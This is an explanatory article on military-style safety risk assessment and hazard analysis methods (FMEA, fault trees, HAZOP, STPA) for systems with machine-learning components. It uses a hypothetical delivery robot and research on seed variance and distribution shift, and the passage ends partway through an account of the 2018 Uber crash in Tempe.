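# Hazard Mitigation Guidance and Safety Risk Assessment for AI Systems

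## How a safety risk assessment works

A safety risk assessment is a procedure for finding the ways a system could cause harm, judging how bad and how likely each one is, and deciding what to do about it. Engineers do one before they expose people to the system and revise it while the system is in use. Builders of aircraft, reactors, railways, medical devices and weapons all use some version of it. In commercial aviation, where such methods are strict, the fatality risk on jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before having a fatal accident. Engineers are now adding machine learning to the same kinds of system, for instance to interpret camera images in self-driving cars, but several parts of the procedure suit it poorly.

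The US military's version is public and states who must do what, including who must sign. It appears in the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard that engineers usually call MIL-STD-882E. Any program whose contract cites the standard must follow its definitions and general requirements. The department amended the text in September 2023, and GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists that amendment as the current edition. A larger revision may follow. A Pentagon briefing, *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard.

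### The vocabulary

A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an event that causes unintended death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. The procedure depends on distinguishing the two. If a truck has a corroded brake line, for example, the hazard is a moving truck that may not be able to stop, and the mishap is a collision. The truck can run with this hazard for months without a collision. The corrosion is a causal factor, a mechanism that triggers the hazard.

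Severity is how bad the mishap would be. The Department of Defense uses four categories, and a mishap falls into a category if it meets any one of that category's criteria.

| Severity | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant, irreversible | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant, reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
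| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Moderate, reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

Likelihood, called "probability" in the standard, is how often to expect the mishap over a stated exposure, such as the life of one truck or of the whole fleet. The choice of exposure matters because a collision that a single truck will almost certainly never have may happen every year across ten thousand of them. The levels run from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million, and a separate level covers hazards that engineers have eliminated. Each program has to write down the numerical definitions it uses.

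Risk is the combination of severity and likelihood. A reactor meltdown and a car crash can both be serious risks, the meltdown because it would be so severe and the crash because crashes are so common. Assessors look up the risk level (high, serious, medium or low) in a risk matrix, a table that gives the risk level for each combination of severity category and likelihood level.

A mitigation is a measure that eliminates the hazard or, failing that, makes the mishap less severe or less likely. The risk that remains afterwards is the residual risk. Engineers commonly use that term, but MIL-STD-882E does not include it among its definitions and instead has terms for the risk at particular moments. Initial risk is the first assessment, which stays fixed as a baseline. Target risk is the level the program manager plans to reach. Event risk applies to one configuration of hardware and software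 during one event, such as a field test.

A safety risk assessment does not identify a point at which a system becomes absolutely safe. Under the military definition, acceptable risk is the risk that the proper authority is willing to accept without further mitigation, so it depends on that authority's decision as well as on the machine. Similarly, the National Academies consider a system safe when its risk falls below what society will tolerate in that setting. This threshold varies, so an aircraft in military service may run risks that nobody would tolerate if it carried paying passengers. The Wright brothers accepted more risk than would be tolerated in either case.

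### The eight elements

MIL-STD-882E divides the work into eight elements. They have a usual order, though a program may have to loop back.

The program manager (the government official responsible for the system) and the contractor first write down how they will manage hazards, which technical and legal requirements apply, and how the proper authority will accept each risk. They also set up a hazard tracking system, a database that both can access. For each hazard, it records the associated mishap, the successive risk ratings, the mitigations that engineers considered and chose, the evidence that those mitigations worked, and who accepted the remaining risk. Much of the later work is filling in this database.

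In the second element, engineers look for hazards in the hardware, the software, the interfaces (including those with people), the intended use and the surroundings, over the whole life of the system up to its disposal. Mishap records help, as do lessons from older or similar systems. In the third element, each hazard gets a severity category and a likelihood level for every mode the system can be in, such as operation, maintenance or transport. For likelihood, measured frequencies are generally preferable if they are representative. Where there are none, the assessor uses verbal descriptions, such as "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item" for the level called "remote".

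In the fourth and fifth elements, engineers work to reduce the risk. They list possible mitigations and estimate how much each would lower it. They try to eliminate the hazard, and where they cannot, they work down an order of precedence that begins with design changes and ends with signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. They then choose mitigations based on cost, feasibility and effectiveness, and implement them. The sixth element is to confirm that the mitigations are in the system and work as their designers expected. The evidence can come from analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection.

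The seventh element is risk acceptance, which must happen before the system exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard. The eighth element continues for the life of the system, as the program office monitors mishap reports and changes in the users, missions, hardware, software and interfaces. If a new hazard appears, or a known one proves worse than it was rated, someone must accept the risk again.

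The elements lean heavily on the second. A hazard that nobody finds gets no rating and no mitigation, and nobody signs for it.

### Who signs

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on the engineering of defence systems, bases who can accept a risk on its level. The program manager can accept low and medium risks. Serious risks go to the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs. High risks go to the component acquisition executive, the senior acquisition official of a military department or agency, or to the defense acquisition executive for the whole department. Before the decision on a serious or high risk, a user representative at an equivalent level must also formally concur. This person represents the units that will use the system or be exposed to the risk.

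The office that signs for serious risks is changing. Lopez (2026), in *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*, reported that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had announced in November 2025 that portfolio acquisition executives would replace the program executive offices. The U.S. Navy has named three of these executives on an interim basis, with broader authority than the officers they succeed. They will presumably take over signing for serious risks.

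For a catastrophic mishap, likelihood alone determines whether a risk that has not been eliminated is rated high, serious or medium. That rating determines whether the risk goes to one of the most senior acquisition officials or no higher than the program manager.

### A delivery robot with a learned component

Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) tested parts of this process on a hypothetical robot in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*. They work on weapons safety and research for the Navy. They invented the robot to find where current methods fail, and based its technology on real naval research.

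In their scenario, two identical robots ride part of the way on pickup trucks, then walk to a single recipient and deliver their packages at the same moment, because the recipient will not wait for a second package. The packages are hazardous and very valuable. For most of the walk, each robot follows GPS waypoints that a mission-planning tool has loaded in advance. A separate switching function detects when the robot is within a certain range of the recipient and then gives control of navigation to a convolutional neural network, a common design for image recognition. The network takes in colour and infrared images, searches them for the recipient's side profile and steers around obstacles. Its output also feeds the part of the robot that controls movement. When the robot recognises the recipient, it slows down, unfastens the package and extends its arms.

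The setting is a built-up area, possibly in the rain, with cars, other robots and many pedestrians, some of whom look very similar to the recipient from the side. The developer has some real images of recipients in profile and many synthetic ones. The background clutter in the training images, such as buildings, rain and night lighting, is also synthetic.

The robot's recognition network is a learned component, meaning its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules.

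Suppose the robot has a motor in its knee. The manufacturer can run several hundred such motors on a test bench until some fail. If four fail in two million combined hours of running, the failure rate is two per million hours. Engineers can also inspect the broken motors to see how they failed, perhaps through a worn bearing or a burnt winding. Defence programs do this routinely. The Department of Defense has engineers define what counts as a failure, test the reliability of the system and its subsystems, analyse how parts can fail and what would follow, and keep recording and correcting failures once the system is in service. The rate measured on the bench applies to the next motor, within limits, because that motor is the same kind of object under the same kind of load.

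The switching function is ordinary written software, so it does not wear out. Every copy of the program is identical and has the same faults, so an engineer learns nothing by running more copies on the same inputs. According to the Department of Defense, the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be derived from historical data. MIL-STD-882E therefore rates software by how severe the consequences of a failure could be and how much control the software has over the hardware.

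An engineer can, however, check hand-written software against its specification. If the specification requires a handover at fifty metres, a reviewer can find the line of code that makes the comparison, and a tester can try forty-nine and fifty-one metres. Complicated decisions can be tested with stricter techniques, such as modified condition/decision coverage, which measures whether the tests have shown that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. These checks establish whether the code meets its specification, but not whether fifty metres was a sensible distance to specify.

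The recognition network has no such line. Training adjusts a network's numerical parameters, which may number in the millions or billions, to reduce a measure of its errors on the training examples. The National Academies note that this rarely brings the errors to zero, and that even a perfect score on the training examples does not guarantee correct results on new images. Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that current methods cannot analyse a trained system the way they can analyse written code. Testing every possible input is feasible in theory for some designs, but it takes so much computing time that it is almost impractical even for small ones.

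They also propose a working test for which functions need special treatment. A function qualifies if its developers built it from approximations, such as simulations or synthetic data, or from only a sample of the cases it will handle. They point out that if the training set held every case, ordinary code would be enough. The test is broad, since even a straight line fitted to a sample of points would qualify, but it isolates the difficulty that these functions will run on inputs nobody has checked.

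The National Academies describe a 5 per cent error rate on ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition benchmark, as excellent, whereas safety engineers expect failure rates below one in a billion from critical subsystems. These rates differ by a factor of fifty million, although the comparison is rough because the first measures mislabelled pictures, which need not hurt anybody, and the second measures failures of a working subsystem.

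An assessor could begin an entry in the robot's hazard tracking system as follows. The hazard is that the robot, near the end of its route, is carrying a hazardous package towards someone other than the recipient. One causal factor is that the network classifies a passer-by's side profile as the recipient's. The mishap is that the robot hands the package to that person, and Nagy and Sivapragasam rate its severity as catastrophic. The assessor still has to fill in the likelihood, risk level, mitigation and accepting authority.

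To fill them, the assessor has to list in advance the ways the network can fail and judge how often each will occur. The look-alike in profile is one that is easy to think of. For the knee motor, bench tests provide both the list and the rates. The procedure depends on the assessor being able to get both for the network as well.

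## Why a specification does not reveal how a learned component will fail

An assessor can find many of the possible failures of hand-written software in its specification, because each requirement is something the program could fail to do. The assessor can then consider what would follow from each failure. For example, the delivery robot's switching function must hand over navigation at a set distance from the recipient, so it could hand over too early, too late or not at all. The recognition network that takes over has a different kind of specification, from which an assessor can learn little about how the network will fail.

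### Two kinds of specification

Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describe the usual software specification as deductive. It sets out how the program should behave in particular situations, either by pairing inputs with outputs or by giving rules the program must follow. Engineers can then check whether the program meets the specification, which is called verification, and whether the specification captures what the people who depend on the system want, which is called validation. For example, they can verify the robot's behaviour by testing whether it hands over at fifty metres, and validate the specification by asking whether fifty metres is a sensible distance.

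An inductive specification consists of a data set and a training objective, usually the measure of error that training reduces. The developers choose both, and the network's behaviour follows from them. No document gives the correct output for an image outside the data set. The objective does not determine that output either, because many different networks can reach the same low score.

Verification therefore has no full standard to check against. A person can judge whether the network has labelled a given picture correctly, but cannot write down the general rule that the network should satisfy. In the National Academies' example, it is unclear how anyone would specify, in terms of pixels, what it means for an image to contain a car. The Academies treat the training examples as the specification and consider it permanently incomplete, because nobody can collect every combination of camera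 image and readings from the other sensors. Safety then depends on assuming smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should produce a response between theirs.

A model can also be dangerous because it accurately reflects its training data. Kroll and Berzins describe a project to predict which pneumonia patients could safely recover at home. One model learned from hospital records that patients with asthma were at low risk. Those patients did have better outcomes, but only because the hospitals admitted them immediately, in some cases straight to critical care. The mistake was discovered because this model's learned rules were readable. A neural network was more accurate, but doctors rejected it because they could not understand why it made its recommendations.

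Engineers can still verify narrower properties. Researchers have proved that one network for avoiding aircraft collisions, small by modern standards, meets certain stated requirements for all possible inputs. Engineers can also set bounds on what a learned component may do and prove that anything within them is safe. Such proofs are valuable, but they cover only the properties that somebody thought to state, and they rely on assumptions about the surroundings that are hard to validate.

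### Equal scores, different behaviour

Developers usually judge a network by its score on test images set aside at random from the same collection as the training images. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that models with similar test scores can behave differently in use. The paper calls a training process underspecified if it could produce many models with about the same test score. This is harmless if the models also behave alike in use, but the process cannot ensure that they do.

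To test this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting values of the parameters. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection, varying only the final stage of training. They tested all 80 models on images with severe artificial corruption and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between models in brackets.

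| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet test | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The 50 copies of ResNet-50 score almost the same on the standard test, but their scores on pixelated images are spread about twenty times as widely. D'Amour and colleagues found no detectable correlation between a copy's two scores, so a developer who kept the copy with the best standard score would be choosing more or less at random for performance on pixelated images. The effect varies a good deal between tests. On ObjectNet, all the copies did badly and scored nearly the same.

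They found the same problem in a medical system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The performance of ten versions, again differing only in random starting values, varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and the actual frequency of disease, was almost the same for two of the versions on the four familiar camera types but differed markedly on the fifth.

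Researchers are still finding differences between models trained with different random seeds. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares robot arms that learn a task from demonstrations, and finds that arms trained with different seeds differ in ability. Some of the variation is noise, since the same trained model scored differently when the researchers tested it twice on the same ten object placements. They detected no difference between seeds for π0.5, a model with prior training. It succeeded in 98 of 150 trials with one seed and 32 of 50 with another, or about 65 per cent each. Prior training may therefore reduce the problem, although with so few trials the researchers could easily have missed a gap of ten percentage points. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that the usual statistical comparisons between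 models ignore the variation between seeds, so claiming that one model is better requires stronger evidence than is usual.

An assessor's test results therefore apply only to the trained network that was tested. Another network trained with the same data set, objective and design can behave differently, for example on a rainy street.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The averages in the table show a larger effect than the spread does. ResNet-50 recognised three images in four, but only one in five when the images were heavily pixelated. The pixelation is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data on which developers train or test a component and the data it receives in use. BiT lost less accuracy, which suggests that bigger models and more data help, but it still failed on nearly half of the pixelated images. Both networks are old, so the exact figures are a poor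 guide to how a current system would perform.

The National Academies identify three causes of distribution shift, and the delivery robot is exposed to all of them. The training data may not cover the whole operating domain, which is the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. The data may be simulated, as the robot's background clutter is. The mix of cases may also change. Training lowers the overall error rate partly by accepting more mistakes on rare cases, so errors increase if those cases become common. Kroll and Berzins give the example of a system that identifies aircraft parts. It could be wrong about every helicopter part, and therefore useless at a helicopter base, but still score well if nearly all the parts in the test came from aeroplanes.

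Conditions also change after testing ends. Kroll and Berzins report that models used at several hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, became less useful over time or did not transfer well between hospitals. Suspected causes included differences in how staff recorded their decisions. A safety engineer who examined only the software would have found no change in it.

A system can be designed to stop when it leaves its operating domain or meets something new, but the detector that triggers the stop is often a learned component with errors of its own. The National Academies explain that networks tend to represent only those features of an image that help with the training task. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones in a feature the network does not represent, the detector may mistake it for a familiar one. Engineers can test a detector on novel examples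 held out of training, but they have to assume that these resemble the new things the system will meet in use. The National Academies found in 2025 that nobody can check this assumption before deployment.

### Small changes to the input

A network can give a different label to an input that is almost identical to one it handles correctly. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples because an attacker can construct them deliberately, but Kroll and Berzins also treat them as evidence about networks in general. These examples undermine the assumption of smoothness, which is that a network responds similarly to similar inputs.

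For small networks, it is sometimes possible to prove that the label given to an image will stay the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a set limit. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the seed. They then ran a verifier, a program that attempts such proofs, on 100 test images per network, with a limit of five minutes per proof.

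The ten networks had nearly the same accuracy, averaging 99.47 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points, but they differed widely in how many images the verifier could prove stable. When each pixel could change by at most 0.007, in the units of the network's input, the verifier proved stability for 54.3 per cent of the images on average, with a standard deviation between networks of 28.9 points. The gap between the best and worst networks reached 83 points. The average fell from 81.6 per cent at a limit of 0.006 to 22.3 per cent at 0.008. The verifier may have run out of time on some images, so an unproved image is not necessarily one that a small change can flip.

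One answer is to train several networks and keep the one with the most proofs, since the proofs apply to that network and not to the training process. Le and Cao object that this treats a lucky seed as an achievement. To check, they split the test images in half and compared each network's results on the two halves. For the digits, networks that did well on one half nearly always did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.97, so selection would have worked. On a second task, spotting frost in images of Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.31. They tested only ten seeds and one small design for each task, which is too little to show when selection can be trusted.

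Such proofs are mostly infeasible for larger networks, so engineers have to test these networks by attacking them. The National Academies report that researchers have not raised accuracy under attack much above 70 per cent on RobustBench, a public benchmark for resistance to adversarial examples.

### Errors that models share

The ImageNet experiment by D'Amour and colleagues suggests that separately trained networks make related mistakes, which an assessor cannot treat as bad luck. Each copy of ResNet-50 was wrong on 24.1 per cent of the standard test images. If the errors were unrelated, two copies would both be wrong on about 5.8 per cent of the images (0.241 × 0.241). Two copies gave different answers on 16.0 per cent of the images. Their answers differ whenever only one copy is wrong, so both must have been wrong on at least 16.1 per cent ((24.1 + 24.1 − 16.0) / 2).

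When exactly one copy is wrong, the two disagree, so exactly one is wrong on at most 16.0 per cent of the images. The two error rates add up to 48.2 per cent, which counts every shared error twice. Subtracting 16.0 leaves 32.2, so both copies are wrong on at least half of that, or 16.1 per cent of the images. That is two thirds of each copy's errors and nearly three times the rate expected if their errors were unrelated. For BiT, the same calculation gives at least three quarters of each copy's errors.

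These models were likely to resemble one another because they shared a design and training images, and the versions of BiT also shared their prior training. Some of the common errors may be faults in the test, such as ambiguous pictures or wrong labels. The result shows that most of the errors remain when the seed changes, but for these reasons it does not establish how much the errors of two networks from different developers would overlap.

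There is less evidence about shared errors in current models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, trained language models with different seeds and measured how much their predicted probabilities for each next token differed. The models first became more alike, then diverged sharply. Later in training, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smaller ones never did. Convergence was less reliable for rare words than for common ones. The study did not count errors, but two models with nearly the same predictions presumably make many of the same ones. If so, larger models may share more errors, which matters to engineers who want to use one model as a backup for another.

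### Hazard contribution modes

None of these mechanisms is a hazard by itself, since a wrong label may do no harm and even a correct one may do a great deal. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) therefore classifies the outputs of a learned component by how they can bring the whole system into a hazardous state. The classification depends on whether an output is expected and whether it is accurate. An output is expected if it fits the performance the developers saw when they validated the component for the conditions in the requirements. It is accurate if it is close enough to the true answer or, where there is no true answer, to the best action according to the training objective.

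The combinations give four modes. The table sets an example from Smith and colleagues beside a possible case for the delivery robot.

| Mode | Example in a vehicle or aircraft | Possible case for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A car correctly locates lane markings, but they are old ones that no longer apply | The network correctly recognises the recipient in a crowd, and the robot unfastens the hazardous package within reach of bystanders |
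| Expected with error | Sensor errors make a lane boundary seem farther away than it is, and the car drifts out of its lane | The network takes a look-alike for the recipient, about as often as it did in testing |
| Unexpected and accurate | A drone banks left to avoid a collision, the best action by its training, when the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right | To arrive in step with the other robot, one robot speeds up on a pavement where that speed endangers pedestrians |
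| Unexpected with error | A car fails to detect a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background | A reflection on a wet street, unlike anything in the synthetic images, makes a passer-by look like the recipient |

A second learned component, which controls the robots' movement, can also cause a mishap. In the scenario by Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, it adjusts each robot's speed and direction so that both packages arrive together. If it gets the timing wrong, the recipient may leave after the first delivery, and the second robot may give its package to somebody else. Nagy and colleagues count that as a catastrophic mishap too, even if the recognition network worked as well as it did in testing.

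The scheme's main practical use is to separate mishaps that look the same. A package delivered to the wrong person could result from an expected error or an unexpected one. An error rate from testing can help estimate the likelihood of an expected error, but it has no clear bearing on unexpected ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that developers can largely prevent the expected modes through better data, objectives and tests, whereas handling the unexpected ones depends more on detecting trouble while the system is running. They support the scheme with examples, not a trial on a real system, and they do not consider it complete. An assessor can use it to decide what kinds of contribution to look for, but still has to identify the specific conditions, such as the wet street.

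### Is ordinary software any different?

Ordinary software also fails in ways that nobody foresaw, and testing can show that it has faults but not that it has none. Kroll and Berzins accept that every automated system will eventually meet a situation its developers did not anticipate. They describe one such case, the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The aircraft's stall warning switched off when the nose was exceptionally high, so lowering the nose, which was the right thing to do, could make the falling aircraft seem to be entering a stall.

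Smith and colleagues likewise concede that their four modes apply to any software whose effects are hard to specify in advance. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021) lists 31 root causes of failure in AI systems, taken from earlier work. Eleven concern the training data or how developers collected and validated it, and four concern the learning algorithm. Most of the other sixteen, including corrupted inputs, overwhelmed operators and hacking, could also affect a conventional program.

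Conventional components also fail in unforeseen ways, as the objection says, but engineers can correct those failures more directly. Once investigators know that a stall warning goes silent at extreme angles, they can find the rule responsible, change it and check the new rule against a corrected requirement. Kroll and Berzins argue that engineers cannot fix a learned component case by case. They can add examples and retrain it, but this may change its behaviour elsewhere, and the experiments with seeds show that even retraining on identical data can produce a network that responds differently to unfamiliar inputs. The retrained component is in effect a new one, so the old test results may not apply to it.

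Learned components and conventional programs differ only in degree, since engineers can prove a good deal about a very small network and may be unable to review a very large conventional program in full. But for networks large enough to recognise people in a street, the difference is big enough to change how engineers have to work. The National Academies concluded in 2025 that today's learned components are not yet good enough for safety-critical use. The statistical methods behind them give too little weight to rare events, and developers cannot promise that a component will work equally well in every condition it may face. The National Academies recommend that developers specify each component by how much training data it needs and how that data must vary. For the robot's network, the data might need to vary in the height and clothing of passers-by, the angle of the light and the amount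 of rain, and somebody still has to think of each of these conditions before the robot meets it.

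## Finding hazards in systems with learned components

Engineers widely use four methods to help them think of such conditions in advance. Each method divides a system into pieces, and the analyst asks the same questions about every piece. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from the parts, fault tree analysis from the mishap, HAZOP from the flows between parts, and STPA from the commands. A learned component causes difficulty for each method, though at different points.

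### Failure modes and effects analysis

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst lists the ways each component could fail, called failure modes, and works out the causes of each one and its effect on the rest of the system. For example, a bearing in the delivery robot's knee motor could seize, which would make the robot fall over. In many versions, a team also scores each failure mode on its severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, commonly from one to ten. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, so a seized bearing with scores of 7, 3 and 4 would get 84. The team deals first with the failure modes that have the highest numbers.

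The robot's recognition network would get a single, uninformative row in this table. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined how machine learning fits the standard for functional safety in road vehicles. They found that learned components have some distinctive faults, such as those in the training set or the learning algorithm, but only one failure mode, an incorrect output for some input. Most software fails in the same way, so they concluded that the standard's existing advice on failure analysis still applies. That is true, but it does not help an assessor much, because the effect depends on which inputs the network gets wrong. Mistaking a litter bin for the recipient is much less serious than mistaking a passer-by for the recipient.

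Developers can list the steps they take to make a network, even if they cannot list the ways it will fail. Factories already use a version of FMEA that examines each step of a manufacturing process. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, most of whom work at the self-driving lorry company Torc, apply it to machine learning in *Introducing The ML FMEA* (2025). They divide the work into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing how the model performs in use, and provide a template with likely failures and mitigations for each.

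If data collection takes too long, the model may learn from data from a season that has ended, so the team should set limits on when and where the data come from. Dirt on a lens can distort the images, and engineers can detect it by comparing current readings with a recorded baseline. A validation set derived from other data in the project can give false confidence, so the team should collect an independent one. Schmitt and colleagues also advise against letting a model go on learning after deployment, because nobody will have validated what it learns.

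Schmitt and colleagues say that specialists already know most of these mitigations but tend to apply them after a model performs badly. The template could therefore be useful as a checklist. Some of its advice doesn't fit the problem well. For delays in importing data, it recommends checks on data quality, which would not make the data arrive any sooner. Identifying a failure in the training pipeline also doesn't show what mishap it could cause. A team that discovers it has too few images of rain still has to work out what the robot might do in the rain. The paper leaves a worked demonstration of the benefits to a later publication, so it offers no evidence that teams find more problems with the template than without it.

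### Fault trees

An analyst building a fault tree starts with one unwanted event and works backwards through its possible causes until they are simple enough to assess, such as the failure of one part. The analyst joins causes with an OR gate if any one of them would be enough, and with an AND gate if all of them must occur together. The analyst can then use the tree to find the smallest combinations of failures that would produce the unwanted event and, if every basic failure has a probability, to calculate the probability of the event.

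Suppose the robot's designers add a second recognition network, and the robot hands over its package only if both networks accept the person. Delivery to a look-alike then requires two errors, which the analyst joins with an AND gate. If each network wrongly accepts one look-alike in a hundred and their errors are unrelated, the probability that both accept the same look-alike is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.

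But separately trained networks can share many of their errors, as the copies of ResNet-50 did. If the robot's two networks shared two thirds of theirs, the probability of both erring at once would be one in 150, about 67 times as high as if their errors were independent. The analyst can add the shared training data to the tree as a common cause, but then needs a probability for it, and even the one in a hundred was invented. A fault tree also includes only the causes that somebody thought of, so it would have no branch for an unforeseen reflection on a wet street.

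### HAZOP

Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) originated in the chemical industry in the 1970s. A team of specialists divides a diagram of the plant into elements called nodes. They then combine guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "early", with attributes of each node, such as flow. Combinations such as "no flow" and "more flow" describe deviations from what the designers intended. For each deviation, the team looks for causes, dangerous consequences and mitigations, and records them in a table. Going through every combination makes the team less likely to consider only the problems its members have met before.

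The method assumes that problems arise only from deviations. A pipe has an intended flow rate, so a deviation is easy to define, but the robot's network has no full specification to deviate from. Some hazards involve no deviation, such as when the network correctly recognises the recipient and the robot unfastens the package within reach of bystanders.

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts HAZOP to three levels: the whole system, the life cycle of the learned component, and the inside of the network. Its example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object-recognition network to find its dock. At the system level, one deviation is "no action", which can leave the vehicle drifting on an erratic path. A possible cause is missing camera data, and an acoustic guidance system could serve as a backup.

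At the life-cycle level, a deviation such as "wrong label" in the training data leads to low accuracy. Qi and colleagues call this a latent hazard because it can cause a mishap only through the rest of the system. Inside the network, one latent hazard is that a badly chosen layer setting discards part of the information in an image.

Some of the old guide words get new meanings. For example, "less" now refers to an amount of data instead of water. Qi and colleagues also add several guide words, including "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that nobody can label) and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered). If the same guide word turns up at two levels, the team checks whether the deviations are connected. For example, "no localisation" in the learned component might be related to "no action" by the vehicle. Qi and colleagues admit that the choice of guide words is subjective,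 and that this check can fail if experts use different words for the same cause. They also sketch a way to link the levels with probabilities, but their figures are only illustrative.

The life-cycle level is the most useful addition. A team doing an ordinary HAZOP of the vehicle might stop at "misclassification", whereas this level leads them to labelling errors that somebody can correct. The analysis inside the network adds less. A deviation such as "wrong extracting" mostly restates that the network got something wrong, and a remedy such as adding layers is general advice. Qi and colleagues analysed one vehicle and did not measure how many of its hazards a team using ordinary HAZOP would have missed.

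### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a newer method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains that STPA accounts for accidents in which no part has failed. The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws the control structure, which shows who or what sends commands to each part of the system and what feedback comes back. The analyst then considers four ways in which each command, or control action, could be unsafe, and finally writes loss scenarios that explain how these unsafe actions could happen.

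For the delivery robot, one loss is the death or injury of a member of the public. One hazard is an unfastened package within reach of anyone other than the recipient. The relevant control action is the command to unfasten the package, which the robot's controller sends when the network's output indicates that the recipient is in front of the robot.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example for the robot |
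|---|---|
| The controller does not send it | The recipient pulls at the fastened package, which breaks loose and falls among passers-by |
| The controller sends it when it should not | The robot unfastens the package in front of a look-alike, or in front of the recipient while bystanders are within reach |
| The controller sends it too early, too late or out of order | The robot unfastens the package while still walking and drops it on a busy pavement |
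| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | The recipient steps away without the package, the catch stays open and the robot walks off with a loose load |

In one possible loss scenario for the second row, the network classifies a passer-by as the recipient on a wet evening. The controller has no other information about the person's identity, so it sends the command, as its designers intended. The resulting constraint is that the controller must not unfasten the package until a signal independent of the network, such as a code from a device the recipient carries, confirms the person's identity and other sensors show that nobody else is within reach. Engineers would still have to turn this constraint into a testable requirement.

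The constraint applies whether the network's mistake comes from a look-alike, a reflection or something nobody has thought of, so the analyst can protect against wrong outputs without predicting which inputs will cause them. But the constraint also means that a robot that never receives the code will keep the package fastened, which is the problem in the first row of the table. The analyst therefore has to check the new design the same way as the old one.

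The learned component causes the most trouble in the last step, where the analyst can write "mistakes a passer-by for the recipient" but cannot directly identify the conditions in which this will happen. An independent check is also harder to find for some of the network's other tasks, such as steering the robot around obstacles, because no device carried by the recipient can confirm that a path is clear.

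The US Army has tried STPA on a much larger problem. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes how the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command fits STPA's four steps into the eight elements of the military risk assessment. The office has to assess drones that depend on remote operators, command posts and other aircraft, and that may fly near civilians, so it is difficult even to decide where the system under analysis ends. Separate specialists usually handle hardware, software, cybersecurity and human factors, but with STPA they can analyse the same commands together.

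When the office applied the method to the Army's planned new helicopters and the drones they would launch, it found missing interfaces and produced test cases that spanned the specialisms. A missing interface is easy to overlook in an FMEA because the analyst starts from a list of things that exist. The finding is encouraging, but its strength is hard to judge because Mutuel does not identify the interfaces or compare the results with those of another method. She also reports that success depends heavily on the choice of team, which needs an experienced facilitator and people who understand operation, maintenance and training. She concludes that such analyses are "not a complete solution" for AI systems whose uses are flexible and uncertain. The office is also adapting how it rates software.

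### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the seconds before the impact. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

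| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
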